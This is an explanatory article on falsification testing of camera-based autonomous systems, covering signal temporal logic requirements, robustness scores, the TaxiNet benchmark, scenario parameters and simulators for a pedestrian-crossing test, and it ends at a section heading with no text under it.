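# Finding distinct failures of vision-based autonomous systems with a falsifier

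## What a falsifier does and why cameras make its work harder

Falsification tests autonomous systems by searching for situations in which they fail. A program called a falsifier picks a situation, runs the system through it in a simulator, and measures how close the run came to breaking a stated safety requirement. It uses that measurement to pick the next situation, and continues until a run breaks the requirement or the falsifier reaches its limit on simulations. Engineers apply the method to cars, aircraft, drones and robots, which researchers call cyber-physical systems because software and a physical body act on each other over time. Yang and Ozay wrote in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) that falsification had drawn much attention over the previous two decades.

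Many autonomous systems now navigate by camera. A neural network turns each image into an estimate of where things are, or directly into a steering command. Its behaviour comes from training data, and nobody can list in advance the images it will get wrong.

A falsifier needs four parts. The system under test is the perception, planning and control software, treated as one unit. The simulator moves the vehicle, renders what its camera would show, and passes the image to that software. The requirement defines precisely what must hold during a run. The search program chooses the scenario, including where the vehicle starts, what the light is like and how a pedestrian walks. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the search program as an adversary that tries to make the system fail by disturbing its environment, for example through sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other road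 users. The search usually treats the system under test as a black box. It needs the outcome of each run but not the network's weights, so it works even on networks far too large to analyse mathematically.

### Verification and the other validation tasks

Verifying a system means proving that no scenario in a given set violates the requirement, while falsifying it means finding a scenario that does, called a counterexample. A counterexample shows that the simulated system can violate the requirement, and anyone can rerun it to confirm the failure. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, because it may not have covered the scenarios that fail. Yang and Ozay acknowledge that their own algorithm can miss failures. An algorithm that never missed one would be able to verify the system, and most verification problems with continuous states are undecidable, meaning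 that no algorithm can solve every instance.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets aside formal proof and distinguishes three tasks for simulation. Here $x$ is a scenario, $f(x)$ is the run it produces, $\psi$ is the requirement, and $p(x)$ is how likely the scenario is in the real environment.

- Falsification: find any $x$ for which $f(x)$ breaks $\psi$.
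- Most-likely failure analysis: among all $x$ for which $f(x)$ breaks $\psi$, find the one with the largest $p(x)$.
- Failure probability estimation: compute the chance that a scenario drawn from $p$ breaks $\psi$.

Finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability both require the model $p(x)$, which has to come from expert judgement or recorded data. Falsification doesn't require $p(x)$, so it can be used on an early prototype, before anyone has such a model, but the first counterexample it finds may be a very unlikely event. The fraction of simulated scenarios that fail is also not an estimate of the failure rate. If 300 of 1,000 scenarios end in a crash, that number is inflated because the search steers towards crashes. A certifying authority that wants to know how often the system will fail needs an estimate of the failure probability.

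### Requirements and robustness

"The car should keep its distance" is too vague for a program to check. Falsification researchers mostly write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. A formula combines inequalities, such as $d > 2$ for a distance $d$ in metres, using "and", "or", "not" and operators over time. "Always", written $\Box$, means the inequality must hold at every moment of the run or of a stated interval. "Eventually", written $\Diamond$, means it must hold at least once. In examples from Corso and colleagues, a vehicle must eventually, within 100 seconds, come within 10 feet of its goal, and two aircraft must always avoid being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment.

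The operators can also be nested. For example, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) includes the requirement that whenever an object is visible to a sensor but undetected, either the sensor detects it or the object leaves view within a set time.

A verdict of true or false gives a search very little to work with, since a near miss and a comfortable run both count as passes. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that says by how much the run meets the requirement (positive) or breaks it (negative). At a single moment, the robustness of $d > 2$ is the margin $d - 2$. For "always" it is the smallest margin over time, because the worst moment decides. For "eventually" it is the largest margin, because one good moment is enough:

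$$\rho(\Box\,(d>2)) = \min_t\,(d(t)-2), \qquad \rho(\Diamond\,(d>2)) = \max_t\,(d(t)-2).$$

"And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "not" flips the sign.

Suppose a car rolls towards a parked van and the simulator records distances of 8, 5, 3.2 and 2.4 m. If the requirement is "always more than 2 m", the margins are 6, 3, 1.2 and 0.4 m. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.4 m, so the run narrowly meets the requirement. If the last distance were 1.7 m, the robustness would be −0.3 m and the run would be a counterexample. The original four distances also meet the requirement "eventually less than 3 m". The margins for that requirement are −5, −2, −0.2 and 0.6 m, and the robustness is the largest of them, 0.6 m.

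Tuncali and colleagues explain that the number is also the radius of a neighbourhood around the run in which every other run gets the same verdict. In the example, a second run must also pass if its recorded distances all differ from the first run's by less than 0.4 m.

Robustness turns falsification into a minimisation problem. The search varies the scenario to lower the robustness, and it can stop at the first negative value without finding the true minimum. Tuncali and colleagues illustrate this with a car on adaptive cruise control following a driver who accelerates and brakes at will. The requirement is that from time 5 onwards the gap between the cars stay greater than zero. One choice of the leading driver's inputs gives a robustness of −1.08, reached at time 5.24, which shows how badly the run failed and when. Many optimisation algorithms can minimise robustness, and they differ mainly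 in how many simulations they need.

### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a benchmark in which an aircraft steers itself along a runway by camera. As Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe it, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 m/s down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, rendered in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway. A neural network reads each photograph and estimates the crosstrack error $p$, which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle from the two estimates, marked here with hats:

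$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

The coefficients make sense if distance is in metres and angles are in degrees. An aircraft 5 m off the centreline and parallel to it then gets a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, a gentle correction, whereas −3.7 radians would be more than half a turn.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) defines failure as reaching the runway's edge, 10 m from the centreline. In STL the requirement is $\Box\,(|p| < 10)$, where $p$ is the offset from the centreline in metres, and the robustness of a run is the minimum of $10 - |p|$ over the run.

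The equations of motion need a check before use. Chakraborty and Bansal write $p_x$ for the crosstrack error and $p_y$ for the position along the runway, and measure $\theta$ from the centreline, but they print $\dot p_x = v\cos\theta$ and $\dot p_y = v\sin\theta$. Set $\theta = 0$, so that the aircraft points straight down the runway. The printed equations then increase its crosstrack error by 5 m every second, and an aircraft rolling perfectly along the centreline would leave the runway after two seconds. The sine and the cosine have changed places. Katz and colleagues change the crosstrack position by $v\,\Delta t\sin\theta$ at each time step, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, likewise give $v\sin\theta$ as its rate of change. The equations that match the stated axes are

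$$\dot p_x = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot p_y = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi,$$

where $L$, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 m, so that $v/L$ is 1 per second. The slip seems confined to the printed formula. Chakraborty and Bansal report that with perfect perception the unsafe starting states lie symmetrically about the centreline, and the cosine version would not produce that symmetry.

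### Why the test must run in closed loop

Each steering command in TaxiNet moves the aircraft, and the aircraft's new position determines the next camera image. A closed-loop test reproduces this cycle of image, estimate, steering and motion. An open-loop test runs the network on a fixed set of images and compares its estimates with the correct values. Open-loop tests take little computation and do find images that the network gets wrong, but they don't show which of those errors would lead to a system failure.

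Suppose the aircraft in the equations above is 5 m to one side of the centreline, pointing 10 degrees away from it, and the steering updates once a second, as in the benchmark. The network gets the heading right but estimates that the aircraft is 5 m to the other side. The steering angle is then −0.7 degrees instead of −8.1, and the aircraft drifts outwards for another second. If the network reads the following photographs correctly, the drift peaks at about 6.3 m, compared with 5.5 m if there were no error. The robustness is 3.7 m, so the run is not a failure. If the network mistakes the side in every photograph, the aircraft leaves the runway after about five and a half seconds. An open-loop test gives the first photograph the same score in both cases.

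Tuncali and colleagues point out that controllers are designed to absorb errors, so an attack that fools the perception network in isolation may have little effect on the vehicle. Sometimes the wrong output is harmless in itself. In Yang and Ozay's example, an obstacle is straight ahead and swerving left may be just as good as swerving right. Chakraborty and Bansal also note that the same prediction error is far more dangerous to a fast drone beside a wall than in an empty hallway. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) asked whether the output of a learning component can make the whole system fail. They treated the question as a search for violations of STL requirements and tried the approach on a model of an automatic emergency braking system.

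### Pixels and the semantic space

Research on adversarial examples has shown that a well-trained network can misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to notice. A falsifier could in principle search for such changes pixel by pixel, but the number of dimensions makes this hard. One full-size TaxiNet photograph has 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers, and a run contains a sequence of photographs. Katz and colleagues worked with images shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels, which still leaves 128 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half produces $2^{128}$ boxes, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The aircraft's crosstrack and heading errors are only two numbers, and when Katz and colleagues cut each into 128 intervals, they had 16,384 cells to examine.

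The space of possible images is large, and almost all of it is meaningless noise. Limiting the search to realistic images would require a definition, in pixels, of everything that looks like a runway, which nobody has.

A falsifier can avoid this problem by searching the quantities from which the simulator draws the image. These scenario parameters and physical states, such as position, heading, colour, weather and time of day, make up the semantic space. Every point in it yields an image that could occur, to the extent that the renderer is faithful. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) proposed doing adversarial analysis in such a space and judging the outcome by system-level requirements. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarises the resulting definition, under which an input is adversarial if it leads the whole system to violate its specification,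 regardless of the network's own output.

Counterexamples from the semantic space are also easier to interpret. Tuncali and colleagues test a detection network on versions of a street scene that differ only in the type of car, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. The network detects both the car and the pedestrian when the car and trousers are blue. When the car and trousers are white, it detects the pedestrian but misses the car. If the type of car is then changed and the colours stay white, it detects the car but misses the pedestrian. No single parameter explains the errors, but an engineer can name the combination that produces each one.

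However, a search finds only failures that the chosen parameters can express. An earlier study of TaxiNet, cited by Katz and colleagues, searched for sequences of image noise and found some that steered the aircraft off the runway. A search over position and time of day would not have found these sequences, and the noise search could not capture skid marks on the tarmac or changes in lighting.

High dimension is an even greater obstacle to proof. To verify TaxiNet at all, Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images resembling a given collection. Theirs generates a runway image for any crosstrack and heading error. Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak report in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) that the verification also required shrinking the images from 200 × 360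 in colour to 8 × 16 in grey and replacing the original image generator with a smaller network. The resulting proof covers aircraft that start anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, and it holds for the images that the generator can produce.

Five years later, Akinwande and colleagues worked at a larger scale, though still not that of a working vehicle. They studied emergency braking with 32 × 32 images and divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. On the grey version, they used 1,043 GPU-hours to prove 6,536 cells safe and find counterexamples in the other 3,464. On the colour version, 1,825 cells remained unresolved after 550 GPU-hours. Falsification took the least computation of any step in their procedure, and plain random sampling found most of the failing runs. Their guarantees apply to the system with the substitute camera, and no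 formal result relates that substitute to a real camera. A falsifier depends on its renderer in the same way, but it can test the full-size network with any simulator that produces images.

### Failures worth finding

A working falsifier can produce counterexamples faster than anyone can study them, and many will be of little use because they have the same cause as those already found. Chakraborty and Bansal traced some TaxiNet failures to a marking at the side of the runway and others to poor light at night. If the same marking causes failures from a thousand starting positions, there is still only one defect to repair. A search that only minimises robustness may stay in that region, because its objective does not reward finding failures with a different cause.

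A useful counterexample also shows a weakness of the particular system being tested. An aircraft that starts 9.9 m from the centreline, pointing 28 degrees outwards, crosses the edge in about four hundredths of a second. No steering could prevent that, so the run gives no information about the network. The same problem arises in traffic. Tuncali and colleagues warn that if the search controls another car and the requirement is simply to avoid collisions, it will drive that car into the vehicle under test in ways that no driver could escape. Yang and Ozay call such cases generic adversarial scenarios, and exclude every starting state from which the disturbances alone can make any controller fail. The remaining failures are controller-specific, meaning that a better controller could have avoided them in the same situation.

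"Better" here refers to that one situation. Yang and Ozay construct a system of six states, two of which can produce the same sensor reading but call for opposite actions. A controller given the true state would be safe in both, but one given only the sensor reading can avoid either failure and not both. When two positions look the same on camera, retraining the network may only move the failure from one position to the other.

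## Setting up the test: requirements, scenario parameters and camera images

Before a search can start, an engineer must decide what counts as a failure, which quantities the search may change, and what will produce the camera images. These decisions determine which failures the search can find, and a poor one can waste thousands of simulations. One example of a scenario to test is a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

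### Pairing a driving rule with a perception rule

The obvious requirement is that the car never hits the pedestrian. If $d$ is the distance between them in metres, and half a metre is the smallest acceptable gap, the rule is $\Box\,(d>0.5)$. Breaking it is serious whatever the cause, so it is a good system-level rule, but it is less useful for directing a search towards camera problems. Tuncali and colleagues simulated a left turn across the path of a car that runs a red light. Collisions were easy to find, but designers could learn little from many of them, such as the unavoidable ones.

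A perception-level rule covers only the software that reads the images. For example, the car must classify a pedestrian correctly within one second of the pedestrian becoming visible. Write $W$ for "the pedestrian is visible to the camera" and $D$ for "the software classifies the pedestrian correctly". In signal temporal logic the rule is

$$\Box\big((W\wedge\neg D)\Rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,1]}(D\vee\neg W)\big).$$

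The last term covers pedestrians who leave view before the second is up.

"Visible" needs its own definition, such as "unobstructed and at least 40 pixels tall". If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, an unobstructed person 1.7 m tall meets this definition up to 42.5 m away. The simulator has the position of every object, so it can compute $W$ without the network.

The formula is also too lenient, because a network that recognises the pedestrian for a single frame every 0.9 seconds satisfies it. Requiring each classification to last, say, half a second would prevent this. At the end of a recording, the formula is too strict. If a pedestrian comes into view 0.3 seconds before the run ends and the software has not classified them by then, the formula counts a violation, even though the one-second limit has not passed. Engineers can avoid this by checking the rule only for pedestrians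 who appear well before the end.

Many violations of the perception rule are harmless, for instance when the pedestrian has already reached the far pavement. Joining the two rules with "and" doesn't help, because a run then fails if it breaks either one. To find perception errors that lead to accidents, the requirement must fail only when both events occur, in the right order. Tuncali and colleagues write such a rule, which looks like this with times chosen for the pedestrian:

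$$\Box\,\neg\Big(\Box_{[0,1]}(d>0.5\,\wedge\,W\wedge\neg D)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{(1,4]}(d\le 0.5)\Big).$$

The part in the large brackets describes a pedestrian who is visible, unclassified and unharmed for a full second, and a car that comes within half a metre of them in the next three seconds. The requirement is that this never happens. In the original, a large error in the estimated position also counts as a perception fault. The three-second limit helps separate perception faults from planning faults. A car travelling at 14 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² stops in two seconds, so if the software recognised the pedestrian more than three seconds before the impact, the fault probably lies in planning or braking.

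Tuncali and colleagues applied all three kinds of rule to a pedestrian who steps out in front of a parked car. Of 195 runs, 67 broke the collision rule, 65 the detection rule and 67 the paired rule. A run can't break the paired rule without a collision, so the equal counts mean that all 67 collisions came shortly after a perception fault and the pairing excluded none of them. This is not surprising, since the car's only sensor was its camera and the test varied colours that might confuse the network. The paired rule had more to exclude in the left-turn scenario. The search found a violation there after 58 runs, and images from a failing run show the car misjudging the other vehicle's position, predicting no collision and braking too late.

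The order of events suggests that the perception fault caused the accident, but as Tuncali and colleagues point out, this is only a correlation. A collision that happens despite good perception doesn't break the paired rule. Checking the plain collision rule on every run as well takes almost no extra computation, and such accidents then at least appear in the log.

### Scores that mislead the search

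A correct requirement can still give the search a useless score. When "and" joins two conditions, robustness is the smaller of their margins. Suppose an engineer requires that the gap always exceed 0.5 m and that the network's confidence in its classification always exceed 0.5. Confidence is at most 1, so its margin is at most 0.5, while the gap's margin can reach tens of metres. Whenever the gap's margin is above 0.5, robustness equals the confidence margin and gives the search no information about the gap's size.

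| Run | Smallest gap | Lowest confidence | Margins | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 m | 0.8 | 8.5 and 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 m | 0.8 | 1.5 and 0.3 | 0.3 |

Run B came much closer to an accident than run A, yet both get the same score, because the gap doesn't affect the score until its margin falls below 0.3 m. Dividing each margin by a typical range, here 10 m for the gap and 0.5 for confidence, gives scores of 0.6 for run A and 0.15 for run B. This scaling doesn't change any verdict, because each margin keeps its sign. The paired rule has the opposite problem. It fails only if both parts fail, so its robustness is the larger of the two margins, and the term with the larger numbers dominates.

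Another remedy is to split each requirement into smaller goals, any one of which violates the requirement if achieved, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) do in *Natural Adversaries*. For example, "the speed stays above 10 and below 100" becomes one goal for driving too slowly and one for driving too fast, and the search records its progress on each. They obtained 82 goals from 24 Chinese traffic laws. Splitting doesn't suit the paired rule, because breaking one half of it is not a failure.

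Yes-or-no signals cause a different problem. Suppose the simulator records $D$ as 1 or 0 and the formula tests whether $D>0.5$. In one scenario the software leaves a visible pedestrian unclassified for 0.2 seconds, and in another for 0.9 seconds. Both meet the one-second rule and score exactly 0.5. At just over one second, the score drops straight to −0.5. Because the score stays constant until the rule is broken, a search that follows it can do no better than guess.

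The engineer can restore the slope with a graded score, equal to one second minus the longest time the pedestrian was visible but unclassified. The two scenarios then score 0.8 and 0.1. The network's confidence could be used instead, but it is also flat when the network returns no detection. Both quantities come from the software's output log.

Under the definition printed by Sun and colleagues, a statement that two things are equal, such as "the light is green", counts as violated even when it is true. They define its robustness as minus the size of the difference between the two sides, so the highest possible value is zero, and they count zero or less as a violation. Assigning a fixed positive value to a true equation avoids this.

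A requirement that only checks whether the task succeeds is too coarse for robot arms. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They replaced one camera's image with a black frame or froze it at the last frame before the fault. π0.5 completed 21.3% of its tasks when the wrist camera was black from the start, and none when that camera was frozen.

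Both results are poor, but the physical consequences differed greatly. With a black image, the arm displaced other objects in 5.3% of episodes and never exerted a sustained force above 100 newtons. With a frozen image, it displaced other objects in 42.7% of episodes and exerted such a force in 36%. Unwanted contact can also occur when the task succeeds. On a real robot with its scene camera blacked out, nine of ten trials succeeded, but in two of those nine the robot touched something it should not have. A test of an arm therefore needs requirements on contact, force and joint speed as well as task success.

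### Choosing scenario parameters and their ranges

Some scenario parameters are continuous, such as speed, and others are discrete, such as the model of a parked car. The difference matters to the search, because 13 m/s lies between 12 and 14 m/s but nothing lies between a van and a hatchback. Tuncali and colleagues varied 13 parameters in their pedestrian scenario:

- the car's initial speed, from 10 to 30 m/s
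- its position in the lane, up to 0.8 m to either side of the centre
- the pedestrian's speed, from 1.5 to 6 m/s
- the model of the parked car, from five options
- nine colour values: red, green and blue for the parked car, the shirt and the trousers.

The parameter ranges affect whether a failure reflects a problem with perception or with braking. In that scenario the car is 1.4 seconds from a collision when the pedestrian is directly in front of it. A car at 30 m/s covers 42 m in that time but needs about 56 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it must start braking earlier. Ranges this wide test the brakes as much as the camera, and Tuncali and colleagues chose the speeds partly for that reason. An engineer mainly interested in perception should start from speeds at which the car can stop if it detects the pedestrian promptly. Very narrow ranges, however, exclude conditions that the car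 will meet on the road.

Camera faults also make good discrete parameters, and they don't require new rendering because the test program only has to overwrite the image. Suh and colleagues varied which of two cameras failed, whether it went black or froze, and whether this happened at the start or after the gripper had closed, giving eight combinations. Runs must be long enough for a fault's effects to show. When the wrist image was frozen, the robot's movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as normal for the first 20 steps, so a test that stopped there would have made the fault look harmless. By steps 50 to 79, the commands bore almost no relation to the normal ones.

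### A short scenario program

Lists of ranges become awkward when one parameter depends on another, for instance when a pedestrian must stand a fixed distance from a car that can start anywhere. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a falsification toolkit that lets engineers define the scenario space either with numerical ranges and finite lists or with a program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes with random elements. One of the paper's Scenic programs recreates a 2017 accident in which a driver turning left hit an autonomous car hidden behind stopped traffic.

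The following program describes the pedestrian crossing in the style of Scenic. A pair of numbers in brackets, such as `(8, 14)`, stands for a random value in that range, and `3.5 @ 0` means 3.5 m to the right and 0 m forward.

```
param sunElevation = (5, 60)             # degrees

# The car under test
ego = Car on egoLane.median,
    with speed (8, 14)                   # m/s

# The crossing point, six seconds ahead
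crossing = OrientedPoint ahead of ego by 6 * ego.speed

# The pedestrian, waiting on the right
walker = Pedestrian at crossing offset by 3.5 @ 0,
    with speed (1, 2),                   # m/s
    with headStart (2.5, 4.5),           # seconds
    with clothing Uniform('dark', 'grey', 'white', 'orange')

# A parked car behind the pedestrian
Car at crossing offset by 3 @ (4, 8),
    with model Uniform('hatchback', 'van', 'pickup'),
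    with color Uniform('black', 'white', 'blue', 'orange')

# Without braking, car and pedestrian would meet
require abs(walker.speed * walker.headStart - 3.5) < 1.2
```

The head start is the time between the pedestrian's first step and the moment the car would arrive if it did not brake. Multiplying it by the walking speed gives the distance the pedestrian has walked by then. The car's centre is 3.5 m from the kerb position, and the two collide if the pedestrian is within about 1.2 m of the car's centre, which is half the car's width (0.9 m) plus half the pedestrian's (0.3 m). The last line rejects all other scenes. About 38% of random draws pass, and the rejected ones take no simulation time.

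The parameter ranges also leave the car enough room to stop. In the tightest case, the car is travelling at 14 m/s and is 35 m away when the pedestrian sets off. It covers 14 m during the one second allowed for classification and another 2.8 m during an assumed 0.2-second brake delay. Braking at 7 m/s² takes a further 14 m. The car stops with 4.2 m to spare, so software that meets the perception rule has enough time to prevent every collision.

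The program includes the parked car because the background can determine whether a network recognises an object in front of it. Dreossi and colleagues tested a car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search varied the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the test car's speed and reaction time. They found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

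### Constraints that keep scenes realistic

Sun and colleagues built a falsifier called TrashFuzz that moves ordinary roadside objects, including bins, benches, trees and hydrants, but only within road-design rules. Without such rules, a search would soon put objects in unrealistic places, such as a rubbish bin in the middle of the road. TrashFuzz describes each object by its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the side, its rotation and its type. The objects have no unusual patterns or shapes, so any misperception comes from the arrangement of things that a driver would ignore.

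TrashFuzz uses 12 rules, translated into formulas from Singapore's code for works on public streets, its guidelines for planting trees, and three companies' advice on placing bins. For example, trees must stand more than 3 m from a lamp post, and bins must be at least half a metre apart. TrashFuzz checks each change against the rules before simulating it and discards any layout that breaks one.

Most random layouts of several objects break at least one rule. Sun and colleagues generated 10,000 random layouts in an area of 150 × 60 m for each number of objects. With one object, 56% of the layouts obeyed every rule, and with seven only 1.6% did. The second figure is close to 0.56⁷, so the objects obey or break the rules almost independently. Placing them one at a time and redrawing only an object that breaks a rule therefore takes much less work. Seven valid objects take about 13 object draws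 on average, whereas redrawing the whole layout after each violation takes more than 60 layouts.

A formula can also fail to express the rule it stands for. One of the 12 rules forbids any object between a bin and the road. Its formula requires that the distance from bin to object plus the distance from object to road be greater than the distance from bin to road. If the distances are measured between single points, this holds for every position except those exactly on the shortest line from bin to road. Random layouts satisfied this rule 100% of the time, which suggests that it excludes nothing, and any constraint with that result is worth checking again.

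Within these limits, TrashFuzz caused Apollo, Baidu's autonomous driving software, to break more than half of the traffic laws that the simulator could test. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to move on. Apollo sometimes classified a bin as a pedestrian and waited for it to cross, or classified two neighbouring bins as one vehicle. In the most dangerous case, it detected a red light as green because of how the bins were arranged. The objects did not cause every violation, since Apollo still broke roughly a third as many goals with no added objects as with seven.

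A layout that meets the constraints is permissible but not necessarily common. The placement rules come mainly from Singapore and the traffic laws from China, so a developer would need to replace both with the rules of the place where the car will drive.

### Rendering images with a game engine

A game engine draws each camera frame from a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the full perception software processes it. Tuncali and colleagues used Webots, a robotics simulator that runs on a standard desktop computer. Their 195 pedestrian runs used only the camera and took 2 hours and 10 minutes, or about 40 seconds each. The left-turn runs added radar and lidar and took about 127 seconds each, while runs of a third scenario, with camera and lidar, took 150 seconds each. The scenarios differ in traffic and possibly in length, so the extra sensors may explain only part of the increase.

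This method can expose errors caused by a particular combination of object, colour, background and light, because the actual network processes every frame. The engine also supplies the true position of every object, which the perception rule needs.

Testing with simulated camera images can miss failures that involve things the rendering engine leaves out or draws unrealistically. The LGSVL simulator, which Sun and colleagues used, shows only round traffic lights, so they could not test laws about arrow signals. Tuncali and colleagues took a detection network trained on real photographs and trained it further on images from their simulator. This makes the test fairer to the network, but the network being tested is no longer the one trained only on real photographs.

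An overloaded test computer can also produce false failures by delaying the images that driving software such as Apollo needs on time. Sun and colleagues ran Apollo and the simulator on separate computers, measured average delays below 0.1 seconds and reproduced each problem at least three times. They still could not completely rule out an effect of the test environment. This uncertainty matters for the red light that Apollo classified as green, because they attribute that error to an overloaded perception system.

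### Skipping the images: perception-error models and fast surrogates

A perception-error model replaces both the camera and the network. The simulator adds the kinds of error a network makes to the true positions of all objects and passes the result to the planner. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) allowed three kinds of error for each road user: a wrong position, a wrong orientation, and a missed detection.

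Their search begins by hiding one road user from the planner for the whole run. If that causes a failure, the search shortens the hidden period by repeated halving until it finds roughly the shortest one that still causes a failure. It then uses random changes to make the errors smaller while preserving the failure. The aim is to find a failure in which the perception output scores as high as possible on standard detection metrics. They attacked two planners across five driving scenarios in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and found perception outputs that scored very highly but still led to planning failures.

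Each run skips drawing images and running the network, so the time it takes depends on the motion simulation and the planner. In a ten-second scenario, locating one end of the gap to within a tenth of a second takes only about seven runs, so locating both ends takes about 14 for each road user.

The method shows which perception errors make the planner fail. For the pedestrian crossing, it could measure how long the car can safely fail to see the pedestrian, and the engineer could use that figure in the perception rule instead of the guess of one second. But it can't show whether any real image would cause such an error. Sadeghi and colleagues found that their failures occupy small, isolated regions of the planner's possible inputs, so a network may seldom produce exactly those errors. The method also needs perception to be separate from planning, so it doesn't work on a network that converts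 images directly into steering commands.

A more realistic error model learns from a detector's actual mistakes. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small network on recorded street scenes to predict when a particular camera-and-lidar detector would find an object and how far off its position would be. They used this network to make their driving system tolerant of typical errors before attacking the system. Such a model produces plausible errors, but only of the kinds found in the recordings.

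In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, Sayom and Garcia (2025) simplify the whole system into a fast surrogate that keeps only the control logic and physics that bear on one requirement. In their example, a drone must release a parachute when its battery runs low in the air, but a programming error blocks the release outside a set range of heights. To find the error, they reduce the drone's many operating modes to two, normal flight and parachute descent, and its physical state to battery level and height. They report that the reduced model reproduces the failure with a fraction of the usual computation.

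This saving is useful for finding logic errors, because the surrogate runs the logic directly. The drone example has no camera, so it gives no evidence about perception errors. A surrogate also can't reveal the effect of anything its designers left out because they thought it was irrelevant. Sayom and Garcia guard against this by running the same configurations on the full system and the surrogate and comparing the verdicts, but the two may still disagree on configurations they didn't try. For a camera system, a surrogate is most useful for checking the planner and brakes before the full-system runs begin.

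### Learned video simulators

A newer alternative is to generate the camera images with a neural network trained on recorded drives. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes one such simulator, developed by the Chinese carmaker XPeng. The simulator takes the test car's motion, the positions of other road users, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights, and generates the next images for seven cameras. It runs in closed loop when connected to the driving software.

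On a machine with four accelerator chips running 12 simulations at once, each simulation waited a median of 8.69 seconds for a new set of seven images. If the software needs ten sets per second, a ten-second run takes more than 14 minutes. Because 12 runs advance together, the machine finishes one about every 78 seconds on average. That is within the range of the Webots runs, but it requires four specialised chips, while Webots runs on a desktop computer.

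The network's advantage is that it can preserve the appearance of a recorded place, including its buildings, barriers and road surface, while the engineer changes the traffic. It can therefore rebuild the surroundings of a failure that happened on the road and then vary it. XPeng's reviewers compared how well versions 1.0 and 1.6 reproduced known failures. Version 1.6 was better in 19% of cases, similar in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. These are the developer's own figures, and "similar" could mean that both versions reproduced the failure or that neither did.

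The main danger for a falsifier is that the video network makes errors. A game engine draws the pedestrian exactly where the scenario puts them, but a video network may draw them badly or not at all. If the driving software then fails to react, the log shows a missed pedestrian, even though the software may have read the image correctly. A search for low robustness will tend to move towards such images because they produce apparent failures.

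XPeng trained a second model to find defects in the generated videos. It flagged only 71.7% of the camera views that human reviewers considered defective, and 73.0% of its flags were correct. Runs can last more than 30 seconds, but the network may not restore an object after a long obstruction. This kind of simulator is therefore poorly suited to scenarios such as a pedestrian disappearing behind a van. Contradictory instructions can also make the scene jump, so the constraints in the scenario program matter even more here than with a game engine.

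### A setup sheet for the pedestrian crossing

The example is meant to find combinations of clothing, background and light that stop the network from recognising a pedestrian in time, so the test must use images. A game engine is the better choice for a first test because it provides the pedestrian's exact position and each run takes few resources.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| System under test | Camera network, planner and brake control, unmodified |
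| Requirement | Never a full second with the pedestrian visible but unclassified, followed within 3 s by a gap of 0.5 m or less |
| Score to minimise | The larger of (1 s − longest miss) / 1 s and (smallest gap − 0.5 m) / 10 m, counting misses in the 4 s before the closest approach |
| Also recorded | Every run in which the gap falls to 0.5 m or less |
| Continuous parameters | Car speed 8–14 m/s; walking speed 1–2 m/s; head start 2.5–4.5 s; parked car 4–8 m beyond the crossing point; sun 5–60° above the horizon |
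| Discrete parameters | Four clothing colours, three parked-car models, four parked-car colours (48 combinations) |
| Constraint | Car and pedestrian would meet if the car did not brake |
| Image source | Game engine, one forward camera |
| Length of run | 12 s of simulated time |
| Time per run | About 40 s, to be measured again on the actual computer |
| Budget | 12 hours, or 1,080 runs: 40 for checking the setup, 1,000 for the search, 40 for repeating failures |

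Suppose the network misses the pedestrian for 1.6 seconds but the car still stops 2.5 m away. The two parts of the score are −0.6 and 0.2. The score is the larger of the two, 0.2, so the run passes. If the same miss leaves a gap of only 0.3 m, the parts are −0.6 and −0.02, so the score is −0.02 and the run is a counterexample.

The 40 checking runs test the setup itself by controlling the perception error. In 20 of them, the planner receives the pedestrian's true position instead of the network's output, and the car should stop every time. A collision would mean a planning or braking fault that better camera software would not fix. In the other 20, the planner receives no pedestrian, and the car should hit the pedestrian every time. If it doesn't, the scenario program contains a mistake, because it should accept only scenes in which the car and pedestrian would meet.

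## Running random tests first, and knowing what they miss

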